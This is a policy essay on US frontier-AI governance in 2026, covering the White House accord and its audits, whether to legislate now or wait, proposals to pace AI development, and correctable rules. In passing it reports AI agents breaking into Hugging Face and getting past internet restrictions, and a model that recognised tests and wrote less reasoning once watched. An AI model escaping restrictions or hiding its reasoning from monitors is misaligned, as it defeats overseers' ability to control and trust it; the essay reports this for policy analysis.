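The current American plan leaves most of the checking to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

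- Internal controls watch for dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

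In October, Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Members of the force met the companies on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by 31 December. The companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

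The companies have to hire their auditors up to a month before they settle the standards that the auditors will check. This looks like a fault caused by haste, since waiting until February would remove it. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts auditors' consulting to prevent much the same conflict.

The hurry may not do much harm, because the companies have known since September that they would need an auditor, and they can replace a bad one later. An auditor could also use January to learn how a company works. It would be more harmful if Congress or the public treated the first reports as proof of safety, since the auditors would have had only a few weeks and no agreed standard.

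### Are there enough auditors?

Whether there are enough qualified auditors depends on what they have to do. The accord asks them to check whether a company's controls work, while the White House said in December that they will "monitor model safety". The first task could mean checking that alarms go to the right person and that staff respond. A large accounting firm could learn to do much of that. Monitoring a model's safety is closer to what AISI and METR do, and far fewer people can do it.

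METR took about eleven weeks to study the pace of AI research at Anthropic. At that speed, one team could complete four studies a year, and two teams could study all six signatories every year. But that study addressed a single question, and the accord also covers hacking, biology, chemistry and unauthorised access. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. The reviewers probably have enough people to check procedures at six companies each year, but not to do a thorough technical review of every major model.

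Outside evaluators also depend on the developer, which can limit what they see or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. A developer can restrict what they publish too, as Anthropic did with METR. Under the accord, the company picks its auditor, and neither has to publish the findings.

State law allows more time. Illinois has adopted annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to a summary of work by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, which gives future auditors some written promises to check. The year or more before the Illinois audits begin could be used to train auditors and agree on standards. But the models may have changed enormously by then. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it will grow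 about ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028. An audit of a company's procedures should stay useful for longer than a test of one model, but only if those procedures still suit what the models can do.

A second California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would as introduced have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Regulators and customers could have seen who had audited whom and which auditors had drawn complaints, though the register would not have made auditors competent. The federal accord has nothing like it, and a company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor.

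## Should binding rules come now or after more evidence?

The White House accord may be starting its audits too early, and Illinois may be starting them too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming hard to change, but the rules that govern them can become hard to change too.

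The report makes no policy recommendations, and its contributors disagree about what to do. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and it judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the break-in doesn't refute that judgement, but anyone using the report to decide how urgently to act would by then have needed more recent evidence.

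### The case for acting now

People can support binding rules now without claiming that a catastrophe is likely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance can't rest only on estimates of probability, because the information is incomplete and the possible losses are much larger than the burden of precaution. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that governance is so far behind AI capabilities that society will at best narrowly avoid some of the worst outcomes. If he is right, a mediocre law in force next year could do more good than an excellent one in 2030.

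Their second argument is that waiting doesn't guarantee a careful law, because lawmakers may write a worse one in a hurry after the next crisis. In June, officials had no suitable law, so they improvised with export controls. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says voluntary reports from the companies have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a plan for government responses "in place before the next major incident".

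Congress may also have an unusual chance to legislate without a crisis. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that a group of business leaders has asked Congress for incident reporting, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A divided government could still block these measures, but public interest might also fade if Congress waits for more evidence.

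The argument for binding rules now is weakest when it moves from "something must be done" to a particular rule. A large possible loss justifies a control only if the control would reduce that loss, and uncertainty about the danger makes it harder to know whether it would.

### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the June order, favours waiting, although he told 80,000 Hours that there is an 80 to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He thinks people are still far from understanding the problem, and that "regulation invites path dependency". A rule written for a mistaken idea of the risk will shape companies, agencies and later laws. One of his examples is open-source AI, which could plausibly limit the power of the largest AI companies. If Congress made it too risky to publish model weights, and the main danger turned out to be concentrated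 power, it would have suppressed one of the remedies.

In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), Ball also argues that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the people demanding something and the government responding. This is a good argument about problems people can see, but it is weaker for a danger that first appears inside a company.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour waiting, though they expect longer timelines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt even useful inventions. They want governments to reduce their uncertainty and build up society's ability to absorb harm, and they warn that restricting who may develop powerful models would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Slow adoption offers less protection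 against hacking, though, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need other businesses to adopt them first.

Early rules can also protect incumbents. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. A legislature can largely avoid this by exempting small developers, but large companies may still influence what the rules require and who counts as small.

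In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock give an example of a rule written for a future that didn't arrive. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, but personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. The prospect of a rule can also do harm. Economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by about 35% when it seemed that liability law might expand. But waiting has the same drawback, since companies can't plan for a law they expect if they don't know what it will say.

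The Trump administration's opposition to state rules is often grouped with Ball's position but differs from it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

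The administration also opposed a bill that would have produced evidence. Utah's HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Its heaviest duties applied only to companies earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Someone who opposes rules only because there is too little evidence should have welcomed most of HB 286, though there is a reasonable argument for one national standard instead of fifty state ones.

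A freeze on state laws is itself an early binding rule, with its own risk of lock-in. One House draft would have imposed a three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to a provision of that length at a panel on 1 December, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Disclosure first

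A third group wants to begin with rules that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues took this approach in their June 2025 report for California, whose governor had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 nine months earlier. They focused on transparency, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. They also argued that evidence-based policy shouldn't wait for harm, since simulations and experience with other industries also count as evidence.

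California passed SB 53 that September. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

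New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the final law, so New York moved from the first camp to the third.

Disclosure laws are less likely to do lasting damage, because a badly designed reporting form wastes time but doesn't keep a useful model off the market. They can also help legislators write the next law. But neither state law lets officials stop a dangerous release. A company can honestly publish a weak framework, and METR found that even Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its research had sped up. A threshold based only on training compute also misses abilities that developers add later. *Governing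 frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) raises this problem about such rules in general, and recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, and revise their controls as they learn.

Winter and Bullock would go further than disclosure. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth funding, given how much is at stake. This is a good argument for a much larger budget than CAISI's $10 million, but a government can't use it to choose between two measures that might each help. Extra capacity also can't stop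 a release that happens before anyone has the power to block it.

### Why irreversibility can favour either side

Economists have a standard way to value waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it. Developers can build later if the land stays wild, but they can't restore the wilderness once they have built on it. Preserving the land therefore has value beyond its expected benefits today. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, but it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

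Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model's weights would benefit society by 10 if the model is harmless and harm it by 30 if the model is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20%. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

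The same numbers can be applied to a law that nobody could repeal. It brings a benefit of 10 if it fits the danger and a loss of 30 if it doesn't, and it has a 20% chance of not fitting. The arithmetic is the same, so the legislature should wait. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as well as its benefits. A company can't recover the money it has spent on compliance, and a country that has driven its researchers abroad may not get them back.

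Calling a decision irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether to regulate, because the answer also depends on which mistake is harder to undo and whether anyone will learn much in the meantime. Publishing weights is almost impossible to undo. Laws vary in how hard they are to undo. Colorado replaced its AI Act after about two years, before it had taken effect, while Britain has kept its list of banned dog breeds for 35 years. A temporary limit on publishing weights should therefore appeal to people in both camps if they believe it would be temporary.

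### What Acemoglu and Lensman's model adds

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model in which society learns about a new technology's dangers over time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the two economists call a disaster. Three quantities describe the risk:

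- μ is the current probability that there will ever be a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that a sector already using the technology can't switch back afterwards.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the yearly expected loss, which is μλη multiplied by the long-run loss from being stuck. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and switching becomes safer. The best path is therefore gradual adoption that starts in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeds up later.

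In the economists' main example, μ starts at 20%, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to spread through the whole economy. At 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60. In this example, damage after a disaster always exceeds the technology's benefits and grows with its power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. With the same numbers, the formula still puts the first switch earlier for the faster technology, at about year 9 instead of year 18.

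In the model, private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but governments rarely know enough to set one. The economists also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can use the technology freely and high-risk ones must wait until a fixed date. They prove that some version of it is better than no regulation.

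The model also shows that a quiet period provides little evidence. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability is μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λ*t*)). With the economists' numbers, 18 quiet months lower it only from 20% to 18.8%. If the disaster would arrive within two years on average, the same 18 months lower it to 10.6%, but a disaster during the wait is also much more likely. A government that delays a law to gather evidence therefore needs to look for it actively, which favors disclosure rules and testing over simply waiting.

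Acemoglu and Lensman's model should not settle the dispute on its own. In the model, faster improvement justifies faster adoption when damage is small compared with the benefits. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. The economists acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause for this reason. Finally, a sector in the model can get stuck with the technology, but the planner can always revise its policy freely, which leaves out Ball's main worry that real governments can't.

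### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that a law passed now has a 40% chance of being flawed, and a law prepared over the next 18 months has a 20% chance. If a crisis comes during those 18 months, legislators will instead pass a law with a 60% chance of being flawed. If *c* is the probability of such a crisis, waiting leads to a flawed law with probability 0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.6*c*, or 0.2 + 0.4*c*. This is lower than 40% only if *c* is below 50%, which is equivalent to a constant monthly chance of about 3.8%.

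Waiting may also allow harm that an early law would have prevented. If *h* is this harm as a share of the damage a flawed law would do, waiting is better only if *c* is below 0.5 − 2.5*h*. For simplicity, this threshold counts all of *h* even if a crisis law arrives early.

| Preventable harm while waiting, as a share of a flawed law's cost | Waiting is better if the chance of a crisis in 18 months is below | Equivalent monthly chance |
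|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 20% or more | Never better | None |

A small chance of catastrophe can dominate this calculation. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a flawed law, and passing the law now would reduce the chance of one over the 18 months by only 0.2 percentage points, *h* is 20%. Winter and Bullock would reply that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a law that delayed it could also make a catastrophe more likely. The result then depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

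Making laws easier to correct favours acting early. If every flawed law did half as much damage, the harm suffered while waiting would be twice as large by comparison. The 10% row would become the 20% row, and waiting would never be better.

The calculation also assumes that an early law would prevent a crisis law, which it might not. The United States already had a drug safety law in 1962, and Congress still amended it after thalidomide. If an early law had only a 50% chance of preventing a crisis law, and waiting did no harm, the break-even chance of a crisis would rise from 50% to 67%. If an early law had no chance of preventing a crisis law, waiting would give better odds of ending up with a sound law unless a crisis were certain.

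Recent events don't give a reliable figure for *c*. Congress passed no emergency law on frontier AI between January and November 2026, but that is compatible with a monthly chance anywhere from almost zero to about 24%. If the June letter counts as a crisis law, the rate was one in eleven months, and the chance of another within 18 months is about 82%, which favours acting now. But the letter lasted only 18 days, so it probably did much less damage than a flawed statute would.

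### What would settle the disagreement?

Some of the disputed facts should become clearer over the next few years.

| Disputed fact | Would favour binding rules now | Would favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
| How often alarm leads to hasty controls | Officials improvise again after the next serious incident | Serious incidents lead only to hearings and ordinary bills |
| Whether an early law prevents a hasty one | States with reporting laws use them to respond to an incident | Those states pass emergency rules anyway |
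| Whether time brings useful evidence | Incident reports mostly repeat what was already public | Reports change experts' views of what a law should require |
| Whether early rules get stuck | California updates its definitions when the technology changes | The definitions stay the same after experts call them outdated |
| Whether rules protect incumbents | New developers keep growing past the thresholds | Developers stop just below them, or stop publishing weights because of the rules |

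California is likely to provide some of this evidence soon. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state to publish a yearly summary of incident reports and to review whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. An incident report that surprised people who already follow AI closely would support starting with disclosure. A year with no reports would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing happened or that companies didn't notice or report incidents.

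The most important disagreement is about how much harm would be irreversible. Waiting for a catastrophe to settle it would be too late, so near misses are the best available evidence. Investigators can find out how long an escaped agent ran before anyone noticed, whether it copied itself or stole anything, and whether its developer could have stopped a more capable one. Ball's willingness to wait looks more reasonable if developers keep catching such agents within hours, and much less reasonable if outsiders keep finding them first, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause.

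## Would slowing AI development allow better rules?

People who disagree about whether to pass binding AI rules now or later mostly take the speed of AI progress as given, but it might be possible to change it. In June, Amodei compared AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard, a wise talking tree, is so slow that the hobbits struggle to get him to defend his forest from the army cutting it down. Most proposals for governing AI try to make political institutions act faster, whereas pacing would deliberately slow AI progress to give them more time.

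AI development would have to slow drastically to match the speed of institutions. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, progress would have to be 4.5 times slower to allow only one doubling during an 18-month phase-in, and twelve times slower to allow only one during a four-year federal rulemaking.

A smaller slowdown could still help by making a crisis less likely while legislators prepare a law. Suppose each doubling brings a 20% chance of an incident that provokes hasty controls. Over 18 months, or 4.5 doublings, the chance of at least one such incident is 1 − 0.8^4.5, or about 63%. At half the speed, it is about 40%. In the earlier comparison between legislating now and waiting 18 months, waiting was better only if the chance of a crisis was below 50%, even ignoring harm in the meantime. Halving the speed would therefore change the answer. But this calculation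 assumes that incidents come from new capabilities. If they come mainly from wider use of existing models, slower development would help much less.

### The proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

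Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) went further and called for slower progress. Two things had persuaded him: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way.
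- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As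 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Others want a halt. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it permanently. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop superintelligence first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would still object to an indefinite pause that included every country. The answer would show how much of Amodei's case depends on China.

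### What could a law limit?

A law could limit the computing power used in a training run, the start of new runs, or the use of AI in AI research. Compliance with each limit is hard to check for a different reason.

| What the law limits | What inspectors could check | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per training run | Chip purchases, electricity use, records of the run | Get more ability from the same computing power |
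| Start of new training runs | Job schedules in large data centres | Call a new model an update of an old one |
| Use of new models in AI research | Access logs and code records | Label capability research as safety research |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. This definition is closer to what people fear, but applying it requires tests that can reliably tell whether a model is above that level.

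Limiting automated research would most directly address Amodei's worry about AI that speeds up its own development. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic already bars it from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Suppose each model helps build the next, and building one takes 60 days, roughly the spacing of the three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October.

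| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Also, if a generation took six months to build, a 60-day wait would add only a third to that time.

Someone inside the company would have to check compliance. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees. Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators have received everything the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Without the research logs, an evaluator who can see a finished model could check its safeguards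 but not whether staff had used it too early.

### What the companies did with their pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent got past its internet restrictions, and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks later.

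OpenAI used the August pause to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). In this account, GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that is right, the pause showed that the tests were inadequate, but nobody had decided in advance what to do in that case.

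In August, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. It later postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow. The company also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also delayed the internal use of one advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees to safety and security work. Anthropic has so far found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

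That sounds like a productive use of six weeks, though Anthropic has not yet shown how many of the problems were serious or how many it has fixed. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* also notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, before the delay, and that both companies say they are slowing down, not stopping.

Anthropic is not obliged to do this again. Its safety policy once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise so as not to slow development, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing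 may seldom be met. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### What would a year be for?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time: running the companies more carefully, learning to interpret what happens inside models, and testing them for longer.

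Governments would have to build tests that models can't easily recognise, and AISI needed five months to build one simulated network. CAISI would have to grow from the 28 people its budget could pay for to perhaps 131, which means hiring two a week for a year. Officials would have to try out their review procedures on real models, and agree with developers on thresholds and on what happens when a model crosses one. A year is probably enough for a first version, but only if Congress provides the money early in that year.

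Genetic engineering offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They used the halt to work out safety rules, meeting at Asilomar in California the next year. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, which it later relaxed as the feared dangers failed to appear. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, however, points out that AI companies are in a gold rush, and that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals may.

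Extra time can also be wasted, as Colorado's long struggle to revise its AI Act suggests. A pause without a work plan could be wasted too, with companies lobbying to end it and agencies waiting to see whether it lasts. Delay also harms people who need treatments that AI could help develop. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many more. 80,000 Hours replies that people could keep using today's models during a slowdown, and that these could still do a great deal for medicine.

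### Rivals

Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that company leaders increasingly agree that the industry may need to slow down, but none can risk doing it alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doesn't accept that a general slowdown is necessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, which suggests that he would leave the decision to each company.

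Trump objects to slowing AI development mainly because of China. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while Amodei puts it at six to twelve months.

If America and China progress at the same speed and America then slows to a fraction *s* of it, an American lead of *L* months disappears after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. At half speed, the lead would last one to two years by Amodei's figures, or two to four years if it is now one to two years. So a president who believes the lead is large has less reason to fear a moderate slowdown than Amodei does. The estimate is too pessimistic if Chinese companies partly copy American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Amodei would also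 restrict chip exports and do more to prevent the theft and copying of models. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a longer slowdown would have to include their developers.

### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much they will produce, and a promise by two companies to delay their next models looks much like such an agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations.

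Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said companies were seeking "barriers to entry" as well as an antitrust exemption, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

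These motives are a good reason not to let the companies set the pace, but they don't show that the pace is safe. Amodei's outline also leaves out two things that a company seeking protection would probably want. He opposes a federal law that would generally stop states from going further, and he says complying with federal rules should not shield companies from lawsuits.

Companies may not need an antitrust waiver for every kind of cooperation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for one. Antitrust experts noted that the authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. But telling a rival about a new jailbreak is quite different from agreeing to postpone a product. *Coordinated Pausing* compares several arrangements, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a law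 requiring developers to pause if evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities. The legal requirement largely avoids the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with a competitor. But it requires Congress to act, so companies can't use it to gain time before a law passes.

### The talks with China

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

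Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

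There is no public sign yet that either country has used the incident channel, or that the two have agreed what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. None of this commits either country to slow down, but reliable incident reports could help each judge whether the other is being careful.

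### A pause made in a hurry

A pause could itself be a flawed control, especially if officials impose it in the week after a disaster. They would have to define what must stop. OpenAI's September announcement covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. A government that copied this wording could stop the tests it needed to decide when development was safe to resume. A narrower ban, on training alone, might not cover a company that gave an old model better tools.

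Ending a pause is also difficult. An official who lifts it may be blamed for the next incident, while companies with idle chips will press for an early end. If they keep buying chips during the pause, some of the delayed progress will happen as soon as it ends. For example, a company that doubled its computing power during a one-year pause could start its next training run at twice the previous size. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan contains no safeguards against the officials who would have the power to stop development.

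These are reasons to settle the terms before a crisis, as the draft SAFE AI Act's sponsors are trying to do with its pacing powers. Amodei's waiting period is easier to define than a general pause, because it starts when a model finishes training and ends after a fixed number of days. But a qualified agency could extend it, and without a limit on extensions, a 60-day wait could become an indefinite ban.

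## How can a rule written quickly be kept correctable?

Congress could write a one-sentence limit on extensions to keep a 60-day wait from turning into an indefinite ban. Legislators in a hurry can add other similar safeguards, though each has a drawback. By December 2026, members of Congress had put several into bills.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, is the most detailed of these bills. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and the very largest to hire independent verification organisations as well. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the new text was still unpublished a week later.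 The July text is therefore the better guide to how the bill's safeguards would work.

### Drafting before the crisis

Rob Wiblin expects that another shock like the Hugging Face breach could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act on AI. He thinks the public may then be angry enough to want AI companies punished, the typical legislator involved will know much less about the subject, and politicians will need a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". He wants people to draft excellent legislation now, while they can still think carefully.

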